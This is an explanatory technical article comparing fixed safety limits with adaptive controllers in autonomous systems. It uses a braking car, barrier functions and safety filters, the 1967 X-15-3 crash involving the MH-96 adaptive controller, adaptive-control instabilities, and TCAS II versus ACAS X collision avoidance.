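# Adaptive safety controllers and fixed safety limits in autonomous systems

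## Fixed limits, adaptive controllers and safety invariants

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its actions based on sensor readings or other inputs, without a person approving each one. Engineers usually add a safeguard that intervenes before the system does harm. The safeguard can be a fixed limit, such as a distance, altitude or blood-sugar level, that designers choose once and that makes the system brake, climb or stop the dose. It can also be an adaptive controller, which changes its limit, its model of the world or its actions as conditions change during operation. Engineers have tried one or both in research aircraft, airliner collision avoidance, insulin pumps, experimental robots and vehicles, and AI agents that operate software tools.

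Comparing adaptive safety controllers with fixed safety limits requires a few terms, mostly from control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with controlling systems whose state changes over time. This section introduces them using the example of a car and an obstacle.

### A braking example

A car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. If it brakes at a constant deceleration a from speed v, it covers a distance of v²/2a before it stops. On a dry road the brakes deliver 8 m/s², so the car needs 400/16 = 25 metres. On ice they deliver 2 m/s², and it needs 100 metres. (Reaction time would add to both figures.)

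Suppose the designers fit automatic braking that triggers 30 metres from an obstacle. On the dry road the car stops with 5 metres to spare, but on ice it is still moving at almost 17 m/s when it reaches the obstacle. Moving the trigger out to 100 metres lets the car stop in time on ice, but on the dry road the car now brakes 75 metres earlier than it has to, every time. An alert or override in a safe situation is called a nuisance intervention, and drivers who get enough of them switch the system off.

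The 30-metre trigger is a static threshold, a limit set at design time that does not change with context or experience. It is meant to protect a safety invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment of operation. Here the invariant is that the gap d to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance, v²/2a. The threshold stays fixed while d, v and a all change. At 20 m/s on a dry road, braking at 30 metres preserves the invariant. At 25 m/s on the same road the car needs 39 metres to stop, so the trigger fails even without ice. At 10 m/s it needs only about 6 metres, so the trigger brakes the car much earlier than necessary.

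An obvious fix is to compute the trigger distance from the current speed, with a held at 8. This is a context-dependent policy, meaning that its response varies with the situation but its rule stays fixed after design. It accounts for speed but not for ice. To account for ice, the car has to estimate a as it drives. This is online adaptation, which means changing a controller's parameters, model or limits during operation based on observations.

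The adaptive limit then depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If the estimate is 10% too high, at 8.8 instead of 8, the car brakes at 22.7 metres and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. If the estimate is still 8 when the car is on ice, the car brakes at 25 metres and hits the obstacle at just over 17 m/s, slightly faster than with the crude 30-metre trigger. An estimate that is too low only makes the car brake early, so a careful designer will set it slightly low and lose part of the benefit of adaptation.

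The estimate of the achievable deceleration a must also hold for the road ahead, but the tyres give information only about the road beneath them. A car 40 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s can stop in time if the road ahead is dry. If those 40 metres are icy, it cannot, and even a perfect estimate of a is too late if it comes only when the car first skids.

### Invariant sets and barrier functions

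A system can be certain to fail before it has broken any safety rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but can no longer stop in time. The paper therefore separates the constraint set, which contains every state in which nothing bad has happened, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the car can still stop. The car in the example is in the constraint set but outside the safe set.

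The smaller set is safe because it is an invariant set, meaning that from every state in it, the available control actions can keep the system inside forever. (Control theorists call such a set "control invariant", and call a set "forward invariant" if one particular controller never lets the system leave it.) For the car, the pairs of distance and speed with d ≥ v²/2a form an invariant set, since full braking never takes the car out of it. The states in which the car is parked also form an invariant set. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, observe that customers may return a robot that stays safe by never moving, and recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe merge. The practical problem is to find an invariant set large enough for the system to do its job.

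A barrier function is a compact way of describing such a set. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly on the set that the designer wants to keep invariant. For the car, h = d − v²/2a will do, which is the number of metres left over after a full stop. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: under mild smoothness conditions, the system stays in the set if and only if h is not decreasing at any point where h = 0. As a rule for a controller this is awkward, because it imposes nothing at all until the last instant. The modern condition applies throughout the set:

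dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant. (In the general form, any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero can stand in place of αh.)

The margin h cannot go negative because the rate at which it may shrink falls in proportion to h and reaches zero when h does. If α = 1 per second, h may shrink at up to 20 metres per second when it is 20 metres, 5 metres per second when it is 5 metres, and 10 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres. In the worst permitted case, h follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero and never crosses it. A computer acts in discrete steps, but if each step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin, the margin still cannot become negative.

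Applied to the car, the condition turns into a braking rule. If the brakes produce a deceleration b, then h changes at the rate −v(1 − b/a), and rearranging the inequality gives

b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

At 20 m/s on the dry road, again with α = 1, the rule requires no braking while h is at least 20 metres, meaning the obstacle is at least 45 metres away. If the car is still travelling at 20 m/s when the obstacle is 35 metres away, h is 10 metres and the rule requires half braking, 4 m/s². At h = 0 it requires full braking, 8 m/s². The occupants feel the car slow gradually from 45 metres instead of making an emergency stop at 25 metres. A larger α would make the braking later and sharper.

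Ames and colleagues point out that the condition also returns the system to the set if noise or a modelling error pushes h below zero, because the right-hand side then becomes positive and h has to rise. This works only if the actuators have capacity left, and a car already at full braking has none. They also prove that if any controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set, h satisfies the condition for some choice of the function that replaces αh, so the condition is not needlessly strict.

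A designer still has to find h. One systematic way is to compute the safety value function, which gives the worst future safety margin from a state if the controller takes the best safe actions from then on. It is zero or positive exactly on the largest possible safe set. For the car, it is again d − v²/2a. In general, though, according to Hsu and colleagues, the computation needed to find it on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the method to about six. Barrier functions are a substitute that takes less computation, but they usually cover only part of the largest safe set, and there is no general method for constructing them.

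### The safety filter and its fallback

Most modern designs use three components. The nominal controller pursues the task, and its commands may be unsafe. The safety filter checks each command and alters or replaces any that would break the invariant. The fallback controller takes over when the filter rejects a command. In the car, these could be the cruise control, a check on h, and full braking. Engineers call the filter a shield when they derive it by formal methods from a model of the system and a written safety specification.

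The safety filter accepts a command only if the fallback could still keep the system safe after the command is carried out. So, if the system starts in a safe state, at each later step either the new command passes this check or the fallback that passed one step earlier is still available. Hsu and colleagues show that the main families of filter all work this way, and that a filter may never use its fallback.

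Filters differ more in how they intervene. The simplest kind switches to the fallback. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues tested this in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* by simulating an inverted pendulum, a 2 kg mass balanced on a one-metre rod, with a nominal controller that applied maximum torque in alternating directions for six seconds. The filter kept the angle and speed within their limits throughout, but it made the torque chatter near the edge of the safe set, which covered only a small part of the states the limits allowed. A filter built on a barrier function avoids the chatter by choosing, at each moment, the command closest to the nominal one that satisfies the barrier condition.

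Engineers call this way of building systems runtime assurance, and it already saves lives. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which the nominal controller was a student pilot in an F-16, who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

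The designers of that system ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Pilots had to be willing to leave it on, and one told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably make pilots turn it off. In a 1995 study of what counts as interference, pilots dived at the ground from various angles and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, since an alert pilot would already have acted.

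ASTM has since published a formal standard for runtime assurance, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions too complex to certify by traditional means, and one of its worked examples is a neural network that adapts the flight control of an unmanned aircraft. Because the safety proof covers the filter and the fallback, which can be simple, developers can make the nominal controller as complex as they like and change it without verifying the safeguard again. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model of the system are invalid when the real system departs significantly from that model.

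### Where learning enters, and three meanings of "adaptive"

Learning is least worrying in the nominal controller, because the filter still checks every command. If the cruise control learns a bad driving style, the ride gets worse and the filter intervenes more often.

Learning can also change the filter's model, which in the car means the estimate of a. An error in that estimate breaks the invariant directly, as the 10% example showed. A third option is to adapt the filter's threshold, the margin at which it intervenes. For example, a designer may have set the filter to act at h = 5 metres instead of zero, and a learning rule may reduce that margin after a run of false alarms. But the margin was presumably there to absorb errors in the model, and several days without incident on dry roads are poor evidence that those errors have gone away.

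The fallback can learn too. A car that learns to steer around obstacles as well as brake can recover from more states, so its safe set grows. But the filter's check assumes that the fallback will behave as predicted, so the check has to change whenever the fallback does. Hsu and colleagues describe designs in which a neural network supplies the fallback. Before accepting a command that relies on this fallback, the filter simulates it under every disturbance the model allows. A poorly trained network then makes the system too cautious but does not cause a crash, as long as the model used in the simulation is right.

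The word "adaptive" is also loose about when the change happens, and people use it for three quite different things:

- A policy that designers optimise offline and then freeze. The car might carry a table of trigger distances for every combination of speed, outside temperature and wiper setting, computed before the car was sold. Its behaviour looks flexible, and it never changes.
- A controller that re-estimates parameters in use. The formula v²/2a stays the same and the value of a moves.
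- A controller that learns a new model or policy in use, for instance a neural network that works out from experience how this particular car slows down, with no fixed formula underneath.

Regulators mainly distinguish the first of these from the rest. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The makers of a learned system can assure it once at design time and again for each update. Nobody can qualify every version of a learning system, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA treats as a research topic. The European regulator, EASA, is also still writing its guidance. Its draft (EASA, 2026), open for comment until August 2026, extends its AI concept paper to reinforcement learning and to operations with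 no human user present.

The distinction between the second and third meanings deserves more attention than it gets in this two-way division. A tester can run the car with *a* set to each whole number from 1 to 9 and see most of the ways re-estimation could change its behavior, but can't make a comparable list of the models a neural network might learn.

### Hard and soft guarantees

A hard guarantee holds at every moment of operation under stated assumptions, while a soft guarantee only bounds the probability or long-run rate of violations. For the car, a hard guarantee might be that it never hits a stationary obstacle, provided that the brakes always deliver at least 2 m/s² of deceleration. A soft guarantee might be that, given the region's weather records, the chance of a collision on any trip is below one in ten thousand.

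Neither the hard guarantee nor the soft one is absolute. The hard guarantee no longer holds if the ice is slicker than the designers assumed. It also restricts the car, which would apparently have to treat every road as ice and keep 100 metres clear. Such guarantees state the conditions under which a specified class of failure will not occur, and Hsu and colleagues call it a misinterpretation to read them as promises of "absolute safety". A soft guarantee permits some failures even when every assumption is true. Hsu and colleagues think that is tolerable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car, where the dangerous events are the rare ones that a statistical assessment can miss.

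Soft guarantees also vary in strength, and their wording is easy to misread. If the chance of a violation is bounded at one in a million per control step, a controller running at ten steps per second can still have up to a 3.5% chance of at least one violation in an hour (36,000 steps), assuming the risks are independent. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a still weaker form, common in reinforcement learning, as a budget: the expected total cost of violations must stay below a set amount, but individual violations are allowed.

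An adaptive limit can carry a hard guarantee. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot exploring a building that it has no map of. The filter rejects any movement after which the robot could not brake to a halt within space that its sensors have already found to be free. The filter's limit changes constantly as the robot updates its map, but the guarantee is hard because the walls stay put and each new observation can only add free space, so a stopping path that was clear remains clear. On the icy road, by contrast, new information can shrink the safe set when the car is already outside the part that remains. Adapting to people poses a similar problem. Hsu and colleagues report that filters that use observed behaviour to narrow their assumptions about nearby humans usually lose the guarantee for all time, unless the designer adds further assumptions about what humans will do.

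### The case for fixing a limit and the case for adapting it

Engineers can easily inspect a static threshold, test teams can try situations on either side of it, and a certifying authority can approve it knowing that the device will respond the same way next year. Operators also learn what it does. The F-16 system flies one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, and its familiarity was a major reason pilots accepted the system. An adaptive system may drift, and the FAA is particularly concerned that it may learn from anomalous or inaccurate information and so weaken the safety profile it had when it entered service. When something goes wrong, investigators also have to reconstruct what the adaptive system's parameters were at the time.

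One argument for adaptive controllers is that a fixed limit strict enough for the worst conditions is too strict for most others. This is more than an inconvenience, because people disable safeguards that interrupt them for no reason. The other argument is that conditions change, as when brakes wear or winter arrives. A fixed policy has no way to correct for distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was tuned for and those in which it is used.

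A designer can combine fixed limits with adaptation, for example by keeping the car's estimate of its braking deceleration, *a*, between 2 and 8 m/s². These limits exclude values that are absurdly low or high and give the test team a finite range to cover. They do not protect a car on ice if its estimate is stuck at 8.

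## The X-15's self-adjusting flight controller and the 1967 crash

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and the pilot glided it to a landing about twelve minutes later. It could exceed Mach 6, six times the speed of sound, and climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air. The tail surfaces that steered it were therefore powerful at some points in a flight and useless at others.

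A flight controller damps unwanted rotation by measuring the rate of rotation, multiplying it by a number called the gain, and moving the tail surfaces by the result. The aircraft wallows if the gain is too low, and if it is too high, each correction overshoots by more than the last and the aircraft oscillates. The gain at which this oscillation starts, called the critical gain, is high in thin air, where the tail surfaces have little effect, and low in dense air.

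Two of the three X-15s had flight controllers whose gain stayed where the pilot set it. The third aircraft, the X-15-3, used Honeywell's MH-96 controller, which adjusted its own gain in flight, an early case of online adaptation. The X-15-3 crashed in November 1967. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the crash the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

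### How the MH-96 set its gain

In the MH-96, moving the stick commanded a rate of rotation. A simple model computed how an ideal aircraft would respond, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller multiplied the difference between the ideal and measured rates by the gain. As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, a high gain made the aircraft follow the model closely, so the designers wanted the gain near critical at all times.

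The gain changer kept the gain near the level at which the control loop would begin to oscillate. Thompson and Welsh describe its steps in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. A filter isolated the part of the control signal near the frequency of that oscillation. A circuit measured the amplitude A of that part and compared it with a fixed set-point S. A motor lowered the gain when A was above S and raised it when A was below.

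The MH-96 adjusted itself without measuring airspeed or altitude and without an accurate table of the aircraft's aerodynamics. In simulator tests, NASA's engineers altered the X-15's basic stability until a pilot could not fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96.

But the adaptation itself depended on a static threshold. The designers had fixed both S and the frequency band, and only the gain changed. The scheme worked only if oscillation in the band meant that the gain was too high, and no oscillation meant that it could be raised. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements also produced signals in the band, which lowered the gain unnecessarily. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, and the gain then rose past its critical value. Thompson and Welsh report both errors in flight. NASA found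 that the gain was away from its critical value most of the time, usually without the pilot noticing.

An excessive gain was more dangerous because the horizontal stabilisers controlled both pitch and roll and could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. If pitch corrections used up all the available movement, none remained for roll. This made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights. One incident began with a modest pitch command while the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical level.

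### The fixed-gain aircraft as a comparison

The three aircraft flew similar missions, so they can be roughly compared. Pilots rated the X-15-3 about as highly as the fixed-gain aircraft in most phases of flight, and higher where the air was thin. The biggest difference came during re-entry. The MH-96's high gain damped oscillations before aerodynamic forces built up, whereas the fixed-gain aircraft were often still oscillating when they reached denser air. The frequency of the oscillations changed there, which made them hard to damp by hand, and a badly timed correction could make them worse.

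In thicker air, both systems damped motion well enough that pilots did not care about the difference. Thompson and Welsh concluded that fixed gains gave satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6. They added that designers could schedule several fixed levels across the flight envelope if a single gain was inadequate. Such a schedule would be a context-dependent policy that required no learning in flight.

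The ratings do not isolate the effect of adaptation, because the MH-96 also brought other improvements. In NASA's report, a pilot credits the system's good handling outside the atmosphere to automatic attitude hold, rate commands and a well-designed side stick, all of which a fixed-gain controller could have had. For re-entry, the pilot credits the high-gain damping, but also the blending of tail surfaces and rocket jets under a single stick.

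The accident record is even weaker evidence of relative safety. The X-15-3 made 65 of the programme's 199 flights, so if the one fatal accident had been equally likely on every flight, the chance of it happening to the X-15-3 would have been about one in three. The X-15-3 also flew to the programme's record altitude, so its missions were not a random sample.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was to fly the X-15 to about 250,000 feet with several experiments on board. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the sequence of events to the second.

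The B-52 released the aircraft at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip began to arc. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. According to Thompson and Welsh, it affected the controller mainly by repeatedly driving the gains below the critical level and slowing their return.

This would have mattered little in the atmosphere, since the X-15 handled acceptably even at minimum gain. At high altitude, however, it also disabled the small rocket jets the pilot needed to steer in near-vacuum. To save fuel, the MH-96 armed these jets when the average gain reached 90% and disarmed them when it fell to 60%. The gain was normally near maximum in thin air, but the electrical noise lowered it, so the jets were off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere. No cockpit indicator showed Adams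 that they were off. The jets also happened to have just rearmed each time he was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded and the fault stayed hidden.

At 10:31:40 Adams began rocking the wings as planned, but he banked beyond the specified angles, and the nose started to drift slowly to the right. He had already reported computer and instrument warning lights. At 10:32:28 he reported he had lost his pitch and roll dampers, which he soon re-engaged. Ground control kept telling him his heading was good.

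At 10:33:05 he switched to the left-hand stick, which fired the jets directly. His main attitude instrument had two display modes, and he appears to have read it as if it were in the other mode. He turned the nose further from the direction of travel until the aircraft was flying sideways at about 240,000 feet. At 10:34:01 he radioed that he was in a spin.

During the spin, a circuit meant to detect a failed gyroscope shut off the yaw damping because the yaw rate exceeded 20 degrees per second, the circuit's threshold for a failure. Meanwhile, Adams's large commands and the fast rotation masked the signal that would have lowered the gains, and all the gains rose to maximum.

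The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, at about 120,000 feet, and entered an inverted dive. The increasingly dense air lowered the critical gain, but the pitch gain stayed high. At 10:34:37 the controller entered a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a fixed size. The stabilisers swept through 20 degrees at their maximum speed, or one full cycle every second and a half. Adams no longer had effective control in pitch or roll. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up.

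Thompson and Welsh blame the crash only partly on adaptation. Faster servos or separate control surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented this particular failure, but they write that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved" because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises.

### Would a modern adaptive controller have survived?

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008). They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand pitch and roll surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin, and the controller's gains entered a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from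 the spin.

They then replaced the MH-96 with a newer design, which adds an adaptive correction to a schedule of gains computed for ten points along the planned trajectory and has a proof of stability. With this controller, the simulated aircraft completed its manoeuvre despite the same failure. They conclude that such a controller would have brought all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights to a safe end, "without a single exception".

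That conclusion is much stronger than the simulation can support. Thompson and Welsh describe noise that lowered the gains and switched off the jets, not a tail surface that lost most of its effect. Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript and wrote that recorded data from the crash were unavailable, although Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the flight in 1970, including the pitch gain and the stabiliser position. The simulation mentions no rocket jets, so it omits the first event in the real sequence. It limits how far the surfaces can move but apparently not how fast, although in the real limit cycle they moved at their maximum speed. It also replaces the pilot with an automatic loop that tracks the planned trajectory, so it cannot reproduce a pilot misreading a display.

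The new controller also relies on measurements of angle of attack and sideslip, which NASA described as unreliable at high altitude. The paper reports no run with the scheduled gains alone, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from adaptation. The simulation does support a narrower claim, that a controller designed for a damaged surface can cope with one where the MH-96 could not. The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more careful and examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

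Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, attribute the accident to a wider set of causes in electrical power, flight control, instruments and cockpit interface design. In their presentation, Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to managers who did not require environmental testing of the experimental equipment. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. They hold that the MH-96's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but that Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he changed sticks, as procedure required.

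### How adaptive controllers go unstable

Control theorists have since worked out several ways in which adaptation can destabilise a system. A small example is enough to show them. Let x be an error that the controller should remove, such as an unwanted pitch rate, and suppose that

dx/dt = −x + 2u + v

where u is the command to the control surface and v is an outside disturbance. The controller applies u = −kx and adapts its gain k by the rule dk/dt = x², so the gain grows for as long as any error remains. Substituting for u gives dx/dt = −(1 + 2k)x + v. On paper, every positive gain is stable and a higher one is always better.

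**Unmodelled fast dynamics.** Real surfaces take time to move. In the best-known counterexample in the field, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, took a system that its designer believes to be the one above without the disturbance, or 2/(s + 1) in engineers' notation. The true system is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

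The second factor adds a lag of about 0.13 seconds. With feedback gain k, the motion now depends on the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

and the standard stability test requires 31 × 259 > 229 + 458k. So the loop is stable only while k is below about 17. At that limit it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, or 2.6 cycles per second. Rohrs and colleagues showed that sinusoidal commands at certain frequencies, or small sinusoidal disturbances, could make standard adaptive laws raise the gain until the loop became unstable. The proofs behind those laws were correct, but they assumed a known limit on the system's complexity, and the extra lag violated it.

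The usual remedy is projection, which stops the adaptation from moving a parameter outside a chosen range. A ceiling of k = 10 would keep this example stable. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) calculates suitable bounds for the Rohrs system and proves that they keep all its signals bounded. The ceiling is hard to choose without knowing the dynamics that the model left out. In experiments on a pressure controller for rocket development, *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) found that projection stopped the parameters from drifting, but that there is no well-defined procedure for setting the bound. The MH-96 already had a maximum gain, but it was suited to thin air and was far too high for the dense air in which the aircraft broke up.

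**Parameter drift and bursting.** If v is a constant disturbance of 1, the error settles near 1/(1 + 2k). This is never zero, so k keeps rising. Solving the adaptation rule gives (1 + 2k)³ ≈ 1 + 6t, with t in seconds, and k reaches 17 after about two hours. By then the error has shrunk from 1 to 0.03, so the controller appears to keep improving until it fails. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains this drift as a form of wind-up, in which the adaptive law keeps adding up an error that it cannot remove.

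Drift can also happen when the signals carry too little information. Suppose the controller must make x follow a steady command r, and it adapts both gains in u = cr − kx. With no disturbance, x settles at r whenever c − k = 0.5, so c = 0.5, k = 0 works, and so does c = 17.5, k = 17. Because both pairs give the same result under a steady command, noise can push both gains upward together without visible effect until the loop starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides the missing information, and in some designs it drives the gains back to safe values. The oscillation then stops and the drift begins again, a cycle engineers call bursting.

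One remedy is a dead zone, which stops adaptation while the error is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the constant disturbance of 1 now raises k only to 4.5. But a disturbance of 4 raises k to 19.5, which makes the system unstable. The dead zone is itself a fixed threshold, and it works only if the designer has a reliable upper limit on the disturbance.

Another remedy is leakage, which steadily pulls the gain back towards zero. With dk/dt = x² − 0.01k and a disturbance of 1, k settles at about 2.6. Leakage makes the remaining error larger, and during calm periods the controller loses its earlier adaptation. If an aircraft is unstable without feedback, the gain can fall until the aircraft becomes unstable again. The newer X-15 design limits this problem by applying leakage only when its parameters exceed a preset size.

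**Saturated actuators.** Suppose u cannot go beyond ±1 and the disturbance is 3. Even at full deflection, the surface cancels only 2 of the 3, so an error of 1 remains whatever the gain. The adaptive law keeps raising k by about 1 per second, and k passes 17 in under 20 seconds instead of two hours. The excessive gain does no harm while the surface is at its limit, but the loop oscillates when the disturbance ends and the surface comes off the limit. The X-15-3's gains were also too high when the aircraft recovered from its spin, though they had risen because of the masked signal.

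The remedy is to calculate how much of the error comes from the gap between the commanded and actual deflection, and adapt only to the rest. Dydek and colleagues write this as e_u = e − e_Δ, where e is the full error and e_Δ is the part due to saturation. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) extends the idea to limits on how fast the surface can move, which the 2008 simulation did not include. In the 2019 simulations, the adaptive loop became unstable without the correction. The correction keeps the controller from adapting wrongly when the surface saturates, but it cannot increase the force the surface produces.

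### Why stability is not enough

Even a perfect proof of stability may leave a safety invariant unprotected. Take an aircraft that is unstable by itself, with dx/dt = 3x + 2u, and use the same controller, u = −kx and dk/dt = x². The standard proof finds a quantity that never increases, and here one choice is

V = x²/2 + (k − 1.5)²

which in fact stays exactly constant. So x and k can never run off to infinity, and x eventually goes to zero. But if the system starts at x = 1 and k = 0, then V = 2.75, and x climbs to 2.35 before it falls. If the tail breaks at x = 2, the aircraft is lost while the controller is still learning, and the theorem remains true. Adapting ten times faster would cut the peak to 1.2, but it would also speed up any drift towards the hidden limit at which fast dynamics take over.

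The X-15-3's final oscillation was also bounded. The stabilisers kept sweeping through the same 20 degrees while the loads reached 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways, according to the account that Dydek and colleagues follow. The critical invariant was that the load stay within the structure's limits, but the gain changer's rule had no term for load.

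## Fixed alert limits and optimised decision tables in aircraft collision avoidance

Unlike the X-15's controller, collision avoidance systems for airliners do not change their own settings in flight. TCAS II (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which airliners carry today, compares each encounter with limits that engineers wrote by hand. Its intended replacement, ACAS X (the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), looks up its response in a table that a computer calculated long before the flight.

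Both systems back up air traffic control and the pilots' own visual lookout. They are meant to prevent a near mid-air collision, which engineers define as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They make one less likely but cannot guarantee to prevent it, and a pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre.

### How TCAS II decides

In 1989, the FAA required large airliners to carry TCAS, after a 1986 collision near Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains the system in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). TCAS II queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and works out their range, bearing and altitude from the replies. The range is accurate, but the bearing is too rough to show which way the other aircraft is heading.

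The main quantity in the logic is the time to closest approach, which is the range divided by the closing speed. Two aircraft 4 nautical miles apart have 40 seconds if they are closing at 360 knots and 80 seconds if they are closing at 180. (TCAS also applies a minimum range, because two aircraft that drift together slowly can get very close while the calculated time is still long.) The limits on this time depend on altitude:

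| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | none |
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350 to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000 to 20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s |

A traffic advisory is a voice alert, "Traffic, traffic", with a warning on the display. It helps the crew find the other aircraft, and airlines train pilots not to manoeuvre in response to it alone. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend, level off or keep to a certain vertical speed. TCAS II issues one only if the aircraft are also close in altitude, or soon will be. Pilots follow it even if it contradicts the air traffic controller. When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate their advisories.

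Near the ground, TCAS II suppresses its alerts in stages. It stops issuing "increase descent" advisories below 1,450 feet, "descend" advisories below 1,100 feet, all resolution advisories below 1,000 feet and all voice alerts below 500 feet. Each cut-off has a margin of 100 feet either way, so resolution advisories stop at 900 feet on the way down and resume at 1,100 feet on the way up.

The times and cut-offs are fixed thresholds that engineers have found hard to change. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, write that the latest version of TCAS, 7.1, took nearly six years to develop and validate although it contained only a few changes.

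### How ACAS X decides

The FAA began research on a successor in 2009, and Holland and her colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory worked on its logic. The designers build a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond to alerts. They also assign penalties for a near mid-air collision and for issuing an alert, strengthening it, reversing it or demanding a large change in vertical speed. A computer then finds the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, so the designers don't write the rules themselves.

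Mathematicians call this kind of problem a Markov decision process. The probabilities for the next moment depend only on the present state s and the action a. The lowest expected cost from a state, J(s), satisfies

J(s) = minimum over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The cost at closest approach is known, because the aircraft either have or have not come too near each other. The computer can therefore work out the costs one step before closest approach, then two steps before, and so on. This method, called dynamic programming, produces a table of the expected cost of each action in each state.

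In flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and velocities of nearby aircraft once per second. Unlike TCAS, which uses a single best estimate, ACAS X keeps a set of weighted possible states and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected cost across the set.

ACAS X is thus a context-dependent policy that does not learn in flight. The NTSB's description of its algorithms as "machine learning-based" is easy to misread, since all the optimisation takes place before the table is installed. The method makes redesign faster. Holland and colleagues went through nine versions of the logic in fifteen months by adjusting the cost function and recomputing the table.

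### One encounter under both systems

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 8,000 feet. A light aircraft approaches head-on at 7,500 feet, and the two are closing at 360 knots, or 0.1 nautical miles per second. If nothing changes, they will pass 500 feet apart. Such encounters are routine in US airspace, and they are also the main source of nuisance alerts. Holland and colleagues report that 51% of the TCAS alerts recorded in US terminal areas came from aircraft keeping 500 feet apart vertically by sight.

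TCAS II issues a traffic advisory at 40 seconds, when the aircraft are about 4 miles apart. At 25 seconds and about 2.5 miles, it applies its altitude test. In this altitude band, a projected separation of less than 600 feet counts as a threat, and the advisory has to aim for at least 350 feet at closest approach. Projecting both paths in a straight line gives 500 feet, so TCAS issues a mild advisory to monitor vertical speed. But if a gust is lifting the light aircraft at 400 feet per minute, the projected separation falls by 167 feet to 333 feet, and TCAS issues an advisory for the airliner to climb.

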